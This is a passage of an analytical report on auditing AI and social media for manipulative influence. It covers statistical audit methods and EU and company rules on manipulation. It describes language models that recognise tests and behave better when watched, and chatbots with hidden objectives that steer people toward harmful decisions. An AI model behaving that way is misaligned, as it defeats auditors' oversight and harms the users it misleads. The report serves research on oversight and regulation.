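An outside auditor could test the system directly, by feeding it inputs and comparing its outputs, instead of running slow experiments with people. The auditor needs only black-box access, which means being able to run the system without seeing its code. The most developed methods of this kind are for social media feeds.

### Decision robustness

*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) proposes an audit for rules that require a platform to treat two kinds of user similarly. For example, a regulator might require that the medical articles about COVID-19 a platform shows a user do not depend on whether the user is left- or right-wing. The auditor invents pairs of users who differ only in their politics, so the audit needs no real person's data.

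The method relies on a chain of causes:

inputs x → parameters θ → feed Z → decisions D

The inputs are everything the platform uses to choose posts, such as a user's reading history. The parameters θ describe the probability distribution from which the platform draws the posts. The user reads the feed and then makes decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

Suppose two otherwise identical people each see a different feed, one produced by the algorithm from input x and the other from input x′. The algorithm is decision-robust to this pair of inputs if nobody could tell with high confidence from the two people's decisions that the inputs were different. This must hold for any set of decisions, from voting to choosing a restaurant.

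The auditor never sees these decisions, but testing the feeds is enough because, by the data-processing inequality, the decisions cannot contain more information about the inputs than the feeds do. The audit has three steps.

1. Run the algorithm on x and x′ to get two feeds of m posts each.
2. Estimate the parameters behind each feed, giving θ and θ′.
3. Flag the platform if (θ−θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ−θ′) ≥ (2/m) χ²(1−ε).

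I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how much one post reveals about the parameters. The left-hand side is the squared difference between the estimates, scaled by how easy the difference is to detect. On the right, ε is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, not a budget in nats. A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom per parameter stays below χ²(1−ε) with probability 1−ε.

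### A feed of 100 posts

Suppose an auditor scores every post by how strongly it supports vaccination, and the scores in each feed follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ. The only parameter is the average score, and the Fisher information is 1/σ². With 100 posts and ε = 0.05, χ²(0.95) is 3.84, so the audit flags the platform if

(difference in averages / σ)² ≥ (2/100) × 3.84 = 0.077.

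This means a difference of at least 0.28 standard deviations. The KL divergence between two such bell curves is half the squared difference, or 0.038 nats per post.

| Posts in each feed | Smallest difference flagged, in standard deviations | KL divergence per post, in nats | KL divergence per feed, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.154 | 3.84 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.038 | 3.84 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.0096 | 3.84 |
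| 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.00038 | 3.84 |

Longer feeds make the test stricter for each post but not for the feed as a whole. The total of 3.84 nats is more than five times the 0.693 nats between an even split and certainty, so passing the test does not by itself limit how far the feed can move a single decision.

The problem is clearer when the true averages differ by less, say 0.1 standard deviations. The audit would flag this difference only 11% of the time. But a reader who averages the scores of all 100 posts, and gets vaccinated if the result is above the midpoint between the two true averages, would get vaccinated 69% of the time with one feed and 31% with the other.

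This is consistent with the definition of decision robustness, because two people's decisions are too little evidence to show that their feeds differed, even though the decisions of two million people would easily show it. Decision robustness therefore protects against detectable differences between individuals, which is a much weaker protection than a small influence budget.

An auditor could tighten the test by running the algorithm many times on the same inputs, provided it selects posts anew each time. Pooling 100 feeds of 100 posts would lower the threshold to 0.028 standard deviations. At that threshold, the total difference for one feed of 100 posts is only 0.038 nats, and the reader's chance of getting vaccinated differs by about 11 percentage points. But platforms may refuse to allow that many queries, because enough queries would let an auditor reconstruct a secret algorithm.

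### What the theorem promises

Cen and Shah prove that, as the number of posts grows, the audit wrongly flags a compliant platform with probability at most ε. With a single parameter, it also becomes the best possible test among those that are more likely to flag a violation than a compliant platform. They have no such result for several parameters, and the theorem does not limit the share of violations that the audit misses in either case.

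The proof assumes that the platform draws posts independently from one distribution in a standard mathematical family. In real feeds, the choice of one post may depend on the others, since a platform may avoid showing two similar posts in a row or save the most gripping one for last.

The auditor must also choose which features of a post to measure. With ten independent features instead of one, the threshold for a difference in a single feature rises from 0.28 to 0.61 standard deviations. But an auditor who measures too few features could miss the difference. Cen and Shah warn that somebody could deliberately choose features that make the rule ineffective.

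If an auditor tests 100 independent pairs of users with ε = 0.05, a fully compliant platform would almost certainly fail at least once. Cen and Shah suggest that the auditor could tolerate a set share of failures. A smaller ε would also reduce false alarms, but larger differences would go undetected.

#### The most gullible user

The auditor must work without knowing how people react to what they read. Cen and Shah therefore use, where possible, the unbiased estimate of the parameters that has the least random error. They interpret this estimate as the belief of a hypothetical "most gullible user", who is swayed by everything in the feed. Someone who supports vaccines whatever they read has a biased estimate, and someone who only skims headlines has a less precise one. They reason that if the feeds would leave even the most gullible user with similar beliefs, other people's decisions should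 be similar too.

The name is slightly misleading, because a reader who treated every post as twice as strong evidence as it was would change their beliefs more than this user. That reader's decisions still couldn't contain more information about the inputs than the feed does, so the statistical argument still holds. However, the audit does not limit how strongly a real person might react.

### Cost and content diversity

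Cen and Shah define the cost of regulation as the most a platform could earn without the audit minus the most it could earn while passing it. They prove that this cost can be zero if some aspect of the feed does not affect the platform's earnings and changing it makes the two feeds hard enough to tell apart.

Suppose a platform earns most when the average scores for left- and right-wing users differ by 0.5 points. If the standard deviation within each feed is 1 point, the platform fails the audit, because 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.28. If it keeps the averages but widens the range of views in each feed until the standard deviation is 2 points, the threshold rises to 0.55 and the platform passes. Right-wing users would then see some medical advice from left-wing outlets, and vice versa.

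The audit therefore rewards diverse feeds without requiring them, which Cen and Shah count as an advantage. But the averages still differ by 0.5 points, so the platform has made the slant harder to detect without reducing it. People who skip posts they disagree with may see almost the same feed as before. The platform may also lose money if users dislike the added posts, in which case the cost is no longer zero.

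### Comparison with a feed the user agreed to

An audit that only compares users with one another would miss a platform that promoted the same candidate to everybody. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) addresses this problem by comparing each user's feed with a baseline feed that the user has consented to. On Twitter, the baseline could be posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

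One auditing method divides the available content into two pools. The baseline pool contains posts from friends and from pages the user follows, while the injected pool contains advertisements and suggested posts. By default, the baseline feed is a random selection from the baseline pool. The actual feed may use both pools, as long as the audit detects no difference between it and the baseline feed.

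The test is almost the same as before. The auditor shuffles the two feeds to hide which is which, then calculates the difference twice, using the Fisher information from each feed in turn. The platform fails if either result is above the threshold for any user tested. To control false alarms across n invented users, the auditor sets the false-alarm rate for each user below 1/n. With 100 users and an overall rate of 5%, the threshold in the example above rises from 0.28 to 0.49 standard deviations.

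Cen and colleagues tried the audit in a simulation that represented each post as a single number, such as an estimate of today's temperature. Feeds had 30 posts, the false-alarm rate was 1%, and the audit tested both the average and the variance. Over 1,000 runs for each kind of feed, the failure rate rose as the feed moved away from the baseline. Feeds slightly more varied than the baseline passed more often than equally distant feeds that were less varied. With these settings, a feed's average has to differ from the baseline's by about 0.78 standard deviations to reach the threshold, so a platform would keep a lot of freedom.

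The researchers acknowledge that the audit would not stop users from seeing conspiracy theories if their baseline feeds contain them. They recommend combining the audit with other rules.

### Protecting the average user

*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2024) argues against designing an audit around the most gullible user, because such a user may be unrealistically gullible, which would cause too many false alarms. An audit that reacted to the slightest change in this user's opinions would also leave everyone else no room to change their minds gradually. And a platform could behave well during a single test and badly at other times.

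The auditor averages over users and follows their feeds over time. In the model, each post has a type, which depends on the type of the post before it. Suppose that after a health post, a user's reference feed shows another health post 20% of the time but the actual feed does so 50% of the time. The auditor compares the two feeds after every type of post and measures each gap by total variation distance. The largest gap is the user's score, and the auditor averages the scores of all users.

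The audit has two thresholds. With enough data, it passes a platform whose average is below the lower threshold and fails one whose average is above the upper threshold, with a set probability of being right in each case. This limits both missed violations and false alarms, but there is no guarantee for platforms whose average is between the thresholds.

The audit takes a lot of data, because the auditor must see what follows every type of post. If the auditor needs 100 examples of each type and one type makes up one in 10,000 posts, it must collect about a million posts from each user's feed. The platform must also supply both feeds for every user, which Huleihel and Refael admit may be difficult.

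Cen and Shah chose to test individual pairs because an average can hide serious harm to a minority. If the limit on the average distance were 0.05, a platform with a million users could entirely replace the feeds of 50,000 and leave the rest alone. Huleihel and Refael concede that a platform could pass while promoting a candidate to the few voters most likely to decide an election. Their method can use the highest score of any user instead of the average, which would catch this.

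Testing individual users has a similar gap. The most gullible user in the audit is the most attentive reader of a feed the auditor has tested, who is not necessarily the user the platform targets most. If none of the auditor's invented users resembles an undecided voter in a marginal district, the audit will not show what such voters see.

| | Cen and Shah | Cen and colleagues | Huleihel and Refael |
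|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds compared | Those of two users who differ in one respect | A user's actual feed and one they agreed to | Each user's actual feed and a reference feed |
| Who is protected | The most attentive reader of each tested feed | The most attentive reader of each tested feed | Users on average |
| Period covered | One feed | One feed | A series of feeds |
| Errors limited by the theorem | False alarms | False alarms | False alarms and missed violations |
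| Tests reported | None | A simple simulation | None; real platforms left to future work |

### Audits on real platforms

These papers report no trials of any of the three methods on a real platform, so they don't show how often an ordinary feed would fail. Researchers have more practical experience with collecting the feeds, which comes before the statistical analysis.

One way to audit a system is to recruit users and record what it shows them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that this captures real behaviour and real feeds but is hard to do on a large scale. The paper proposes using fake accounts instead, each run by an AI agent with a detailed description of the person it is playing. Older fake accounts mostly followed fixed rules, such as clicking on every post about one subject.

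An auditor can also study how feeds affect decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes audits in which a browser extension changes people's search results or social media feeds and researchers observe how those people respond. Such an audit could show whether a difference of 0.28 standard deviations matters to real readers. The paper also treats the number of queries an audit needs as an open problem.

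Platforms have a reason to cheat on audits. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines how they can do so when audited for unfair discrimination, and finds that auditors are harder to fool if they have independent knowledge to check the platform's answers against. For a feed, this knowledge could be a set of posts that volunteers have recorded. The paper calls for continuous or adaptive audits, because a single inspection cannot ensure lasting compliance.

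*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to run a system. Cen and Shah consider it a strength that their audit needs only this black-box access, because platforms resist giving more and the audit still works when the algorithm changes.

### Conversational systems

An auditor could apply the same test to the hospital's assistant. Suppose its advice is not allowed to depend on whether a patient has private insurance. The auditor sends messages from invented patients who differ only in their insurance, and records whether each reply recommends surgery. If the assistant recommends surgery about half the time, 100 replies to each group are enough to flag a difference of about 14 percentage points. Flagging a difference of one point takes about 19,000 replies to each group. An experiment of that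 size would be huge with human participants, but software can send that many messages cheaply.

However, a count of recommendations leaves out most of a reply's content. The assistant could recommend surgery equally often to both groups but frighten only the insured patients about waiting. Checking its instructions for forbidden tactics would not be enough either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful decisions without being told which tactics to use.

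A conversation also violates the assumption that posts are independent, because each reply depends on what the patient has just said. The auditor could give the assistant the same conversation so far for both patients and compare only the next reply. This would miss any influence the assistant has by leading the two conversations in different directions. To detect that, the auditor needs simulated patients who respond as real ones would, but existing simulations are not reliable enough.

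#### Memory and repeated sessions

Many assistants remember earlier conversations, so the inputs may include details from months of conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of memory in ChatGPT, finds that the system makes most memory updates without the user asking. An auditor who opens a new account therefore tests an assistant with no stored information about the patient, which may behave differently from the one that long-term users have.

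An auditor can use invented users to build up a history with a system. *MemAudit* (2026) does this to test whether an assistant's memory captures what users have revealed about themselves. Researchers can check this because they wrote the users' profiles. All the profiles are of people in the United States, and a low score does not always show which part of the system failed. The paper does not test whether a system uses its memory to influence anyone.

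Small influences also add up over sessions, and testing each session separately is a poor way to find them. In the example with 100 posts, the audit had an 11% chance of flagging a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. If the same difference persisted for 20 sessions and the auditor pooled all 2,000 posts, the chance would be 88%.

#### Several systems and one person

A patient may use the hospital's assistant, an AI search engine and an insurer's chatbot. If each is allowed to add 0.02 nats of influence, the patient's chance of choosing surgery could rise from 50% to 67%, although no single system could raise it above 60%. Each company would pass its own audit. To measure the combined effect, an auditor would need access to all three systems and would have to know which ones the patient used and in what order.

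#### Models that recognise tests

A language model might recognise a test from the wording of a message and behave better than usual, without the staff or special software a platform needs to treat auditors differently. Researchers therefore try to make tests look ordinary. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of tests for auditing methods, instructs its simulated users to act like human users and never mention testing. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has an auditing model take over an existing session and continue it as the same user. In one version, the auditing model only observes and puts no pressure on the system. These methods make a test harder to recognise, but a model that does well may still have recognised it.

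The company may also change the model after the audit. *KBF* (2026) describes a way to detect a different model by counting how many of its answers differ from a reference model's. With 200 questions, the method distinguished Claude Sonnet 4.6 from GPT-5.4 in 99 of 100 random selections of questions. When the researchers stopped requiring GPT-5.4 to answer each question consistently, the method succeeded in 49, because the test had to allow for more random mismatches. Telling two companies' models apart is probably easier than detecting a slightly retrained version of one model, and slight retraining might be all a company needs to change the model's influence on users.

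#### Who supplies the baseline

Cen and colleagues assume that the platform gives the auditor access to the baseline algorithm. This is reasonable for a chronological feed, because anyone can check it. Huleihel and Refael's example of a reference feed requires more judgement. It keeps posts that serve the user or earn advertising revenue, and removes only those that serve the platform in other ways, such as by running experiments on users. Against that baseline, ordinary advertising would count as having no influence.

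A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a chronological feed. The company could offer an earlier version of its model as a baseline, or the same model without certain instructions, but either may already favour the company's interests. Suppose a clinic's assistant recommends surgery to 70% of patients, and a neutral adviser would recommend it to 50%. With 100 replies from each, the audit would usually flag the difference of 20 percentage points. If the clinic instead supplies a baseline assistant that recommends surgery to 60%, the difference is 10 points and the clinic would usually pass.

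## Legal bans and company thresholds on manipulation

The main rules on manipulation by AI systems are a ban in EU law, a voluntary EU code of practice and the safety policies of AI companies. They describe the influence they cover in words such as "appreciably" and "substantially", and none sets an influence budget that an auditor could check a system against.

### The ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has prohibited manipulative AI systems since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that the ban applies only to systems that meet all of its conditions.

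The table applies the conditions to the clinic's assistant that describes the worse of two treatments by its success rate and the better one by its failure rate. This wording raised the share of patients choosing the worse treatment from 50% to 55%.

| Condition | The clinic's assistant | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The slanted wording may qualify | None without a definition of manipulation |
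| It materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to | Five more patients in 100 choose the worse treatment | Divergence from a baseline |
| It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Patients do not notice the effect of the wording | Choices with and without an explanation of the wording |
| It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Depends on how much worse the treatment is | A scale of how bad each outcome is |

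An influence budget covers only the second row. Even there, the Act doesn't say how large a distortion must be to count as material.

The Act's ban also requires that people make a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", but the Act does not specify the baseline for that comparison. Among 1,000 of the clinic's patients, 550 choose the worse treatment, compared with 500 who would have chosen it without the wording. If the wording pushes nobody towards the better treatment, it changed the decision of 50 of the 550, or 9%. An individual patient would struggle to prove that she was one of the 50. But the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so a regulator might be able to rely on the 50 extra patients without identifying them.

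Causation is easier to prove when the outcome is rare, so the legal test is strongest in the cases where a KL budget is weakest. Suppose an assistant raises the share of patients refusing a treatment from 1% to 8.1%, the most that a budget of 0.1 nats allows. On the same assumption, 88% of those who refuse do so because of the assistant.

#### Intent and lawful persuasion

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines to mean that the ban applies only if the system's provider or deployer intends to cause significant harm. The Act's wording is broader. It covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and it includes harm that is only likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies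 even if nobody intended to manipulate. The disagreement matters for models that learn to manipulate from user feedback, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, because their developers may not have intended it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each element of the ban. They exclude "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World describes as persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. If the clinic's assistant disclosed its aim and presented the evidence fairly, it could probably move patients from 50% to 90% without breaking the law, but a budget of 0.1 nats would forbid that. The Commission's guidelines are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), so the courts ultimately decide what counts as lawful persuasion.

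Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, as the disability-services network EPR explains. The ban applies whatever technique the system uses, but only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion must again go beyond lawful persuasion. A clinic whose AI system frightened patients in debt into taking expensive loans for surgery might break this rule. Anxiety about an operation is not a listed vulnerability, so targeting anxious patients would more naturally fall under 5(1)(a).

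The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, extended Article 5 to AI-generated child sexual abuse material but seems not to have changed the manipulation rules. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an unofficial guide to the amended article, still describes the manipulation ban as requiring both material distortion and significant harm, and warns that calling it a ban on "manipulative AI" makes it sound much wider than it is.

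Under the Act, regulators can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The EU code of practice

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should look for dangers before releasing them. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI.

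The code defines harmful manipulation as the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition is broader than Article 5 because ordinary persuasion can qualify, but narrower in who counts as a victim. A clinic that misled its own patients would probably fall outside it.

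METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might comply. The company divides each risk into tiers according to what a model can do, and sets out the safeguards each tier requires. It then tests its models, normally using both its own staff and independent evaluators, and releases a model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

METR's draft gives numbers for the other risks. A model reaches the first tier for cyberattacks when it has a 50% chance of solving problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. The tier for chemical and biological weapons refers to attacks that kill more than 100 people. For harmful manipulation, the draft says a developer should define a measurable tier but leaves the definition blank. It does suggest safeguards, such as not training a model to influence users' opinions surreptitiously and monitoring for large-scale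 political propaganda.

### Google DeepMind's capability level

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. A model reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

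The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It uses "alert thresholds" to detect when a model may be approaching the critical level. If a model crosses one, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, the company must write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve the release. The framework also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model.

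A Google DeepMind representative told Axios (2025) that the company's tests for manipulation include human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) links the critical level to its experiments comparing Gemini with slanted cards, but the framework doesn't specify what result would count as a "substantial" change. It calls the level exploratory and research on the subject "nascent".

When the company decides whether to release a model, it may judge the remaining risk against another baseline, which is what other publicly available models can do. If a competitor's model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, a new release may appear to add little risk. Several companies reasoning this way could each add a little influence while the total kept growing, much as the influence of the hospital's assistant grew over six small updates.

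The framework has a lower level, covering significant but not severe harm, for biological weapons and some other risks but not for manipulation. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the lower levels but criticises the lack of outside accountability. The framework says outsiders may be involved as needed, but it doesn't specify when they would be involved, what they would see or who can block a release.

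### OpenAI's changing treatment of persuasion

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) graded four risks, including persuasion, from low to critical. The second version (2025) tracks three kinds of capability, and persuasion is not one of them.

Under its updated risk framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Experiments with tens of thousands of people have shown that persuasion is measurable. Persuasion fits the "immediate or irreversible" criterion less well, because a slow change in the opinions of millions of people is not immediate, and most of the measured effect of a single conversation fades.

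OpenAI explained that its rules already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, and that it builds in safeguards to support this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He considered including persuasion one of the best things about the framework's first version, and objects to defending only against threats that somebody can already describe in detail. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion out of its core risks, perhaps to treat it as a wider question for society and regulators.

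OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with EU and Californian rules. It covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It sets out three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, because OpenAI's method for assessing manipulation is still at an early stage. The company argues that monitoring a model after release often works better for this risk than testing it beforehand. For example, a propaganda campaign may consist of posts that look harmless individually.

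The numbers in OpenAI's framework measure harm rather than influence. Severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. An AI system that changed 100,000 votes would meet neither threshold, so OpenAI could classify it as severe only on other grounds. For biological weapons, the framework compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Using a fixed date for influence too would keep the baseline from shifting as AI spreads, but the comparison would become more hypothetical every year.

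OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applied the framework to the cyberattack risks of an upcoming model.

### A numerical warning line

Shanghai AI Lab has come closest to setting a numerical threshold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes a "yellow line" for models whose attempts at persuasion succeed more than 60% of the time. Models that cross it would need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A "red line" would require the developer to suspend work on the model, but the laboratory gives no comparable figure for it.

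The study recruited 8,913 people to talk to ten models, which were instructed to pose as helpful assistants while pushing a hidden position. Participants rated their opinion from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation. Most models fell in the yellow zone. The success rate compares each person's opinion only with their earlier one, so it includes changes that would have happened anyway. It also doesn't show how much people's opinions changed.

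Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February with tests of ten newly released models. They found recent reasoning models considerably more persuasive than earlier generations. The tests measured how well the models persuaded other AI models, so the results are limited evidence about influence on people.

| Rule | What triggers action | Who measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
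| Article 5 of the AI Act | Distorted behaviour with actual or likely significant harm | Regulators and courts | A ban and fines |
| EU code of practice | A risk tier that the company defines | The company, normally with outside evaluators | Safeguards, or no release |
| Google DeepMind | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour enough to add severe harm | The company, with outsiders as needed | A safety case and internal approval |
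| OpenAI | No fixed level for manipulation | The company, mainly by monitoring use | Investigation and further safeguards |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Persuasion succeeds more than 60% of the time | The laboratory | Stronger safeguards and controlled release |

### The case for a number

A company cannot tell from Article 5 whether a shift of five percentage points is "material". With a numerical limit, it could run a trial before release and know roughly whether it complied. Regulators could hold every company to the same standard, and nobody would have to prove intent. It would also be easier to notice a company raising its own limit from 0.1 to 0.2 nats than changing what it counts as "substantial", which it can do privately.

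Companies and regulators could still dispute whether an assistant complies with a numerical limit, and the regulator's choice of who carries the burden of proof could matter more than the limit itself. Suppose a regulator lets an assistant shift patients from an even split by at most ten percentage points, and tests this by comparing 500 patients who use it with 500 who don't. The margin of error is about six points. The measured shift must be below about four points if the company has to prove compliance, but above about 16 if the regulator has to prove a violation.

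### Free speech and other objections

The strongest objection to a cap on influence is that it penalises speech for being convincing. The doctor's warning about blood thinners changed patients' plans by 1.758 nats because it was true and important. A cap could stop an AI system from giving the same warning, and would restrict both patients' access to information and the company's freedom to speak.

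The US Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when it struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions to tailor their sales pitches. The court held that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. It is less clear how far this protection extends to AI-written text, and a government could argue that an AI system differs from a human salesperson because it can talk to millions of people at once. But a legal cap on political or medical persuasion would probably face a challenge on these grounds, whereas a company can adopt one voluntarily.

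Article 5 partly avoids the problem by applying only when there is both a manipulative technique and significant harm. But regulators then have to judge both, which a numerical limit was meant to make unnecessary.

A system could also stay within a budget while badly harming a small minority, like the assistant that could lead thousands of patients in a million to refuse life-saving treatment. Under Article 5, significant harm to one person can be enough for the ban to apply.

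These objections are weaker if exceeding the number leads to an investigation instead of a ban. Google's alert thresholds and the Shanghai yellow line work this way. A company whose assistant moved patients by more than ten points would have to show what the assistant had told them and whether it was accurate. The doctor's warning would pass such a review. The small minority would still need a separate rule on serious harm, because harm to so few people might never make the system exceed the number.

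### Who could choose the number

Someone would have to choose both ε and the baseline, and the baseline may matter more. In the earlier comparison of six baselines, one hospital assistant's influence ranged from 0.005 to 0.192 nats, a factor of nearly 40.

Users have a strong claim to set the limit, since it protects their own judgement. A patient might accept any amount of influence on how to do back exercises but very little on whether to have surgery. But few people could choose a value in nats, so most would keep the default, and whoever set it would be choosing for them. The assistant could also influence the user's choice. In an election, consent from individual users is not enough, because the result also affects people who never used the system.

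Providers know their systems best and can revise a limit quickly. But they also profit from influence, and they can drop a limit without anyone's permission, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its framework.

A regulator answers to courts and legislators and can impose one standard on every company. But it is an awkward choice to set limits on political topics, because a cap on persuasion favours whatever people would believe without the AI system. A government that is ahead in the polls therefore benefits from a strict cap (a small ε).

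A public process could reduce this conflict. A random sample of citizens could hear from experts and then decide, as in the deliberative polls behind *DeliberationBench*. The organisers could ask how many of 100 evenly split patients an assistant may sway, rather than asking about nats. An answer of one corresponds to a budget of 0.0002 nats, ten to 0.02 and twenty to 0.082. The process would be slow, and a majority might accept risks that fall mainly on a vulnerable minority.

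Several parties could share the choice. A public process could set the maximum influence allowed in high-stakes decisions, and users could ask for a stricter limit. A regulator could set the baseline and check the measurements. The provider would supply the data but should not choose the baseline, because it could then change its measured influence without changing the system.
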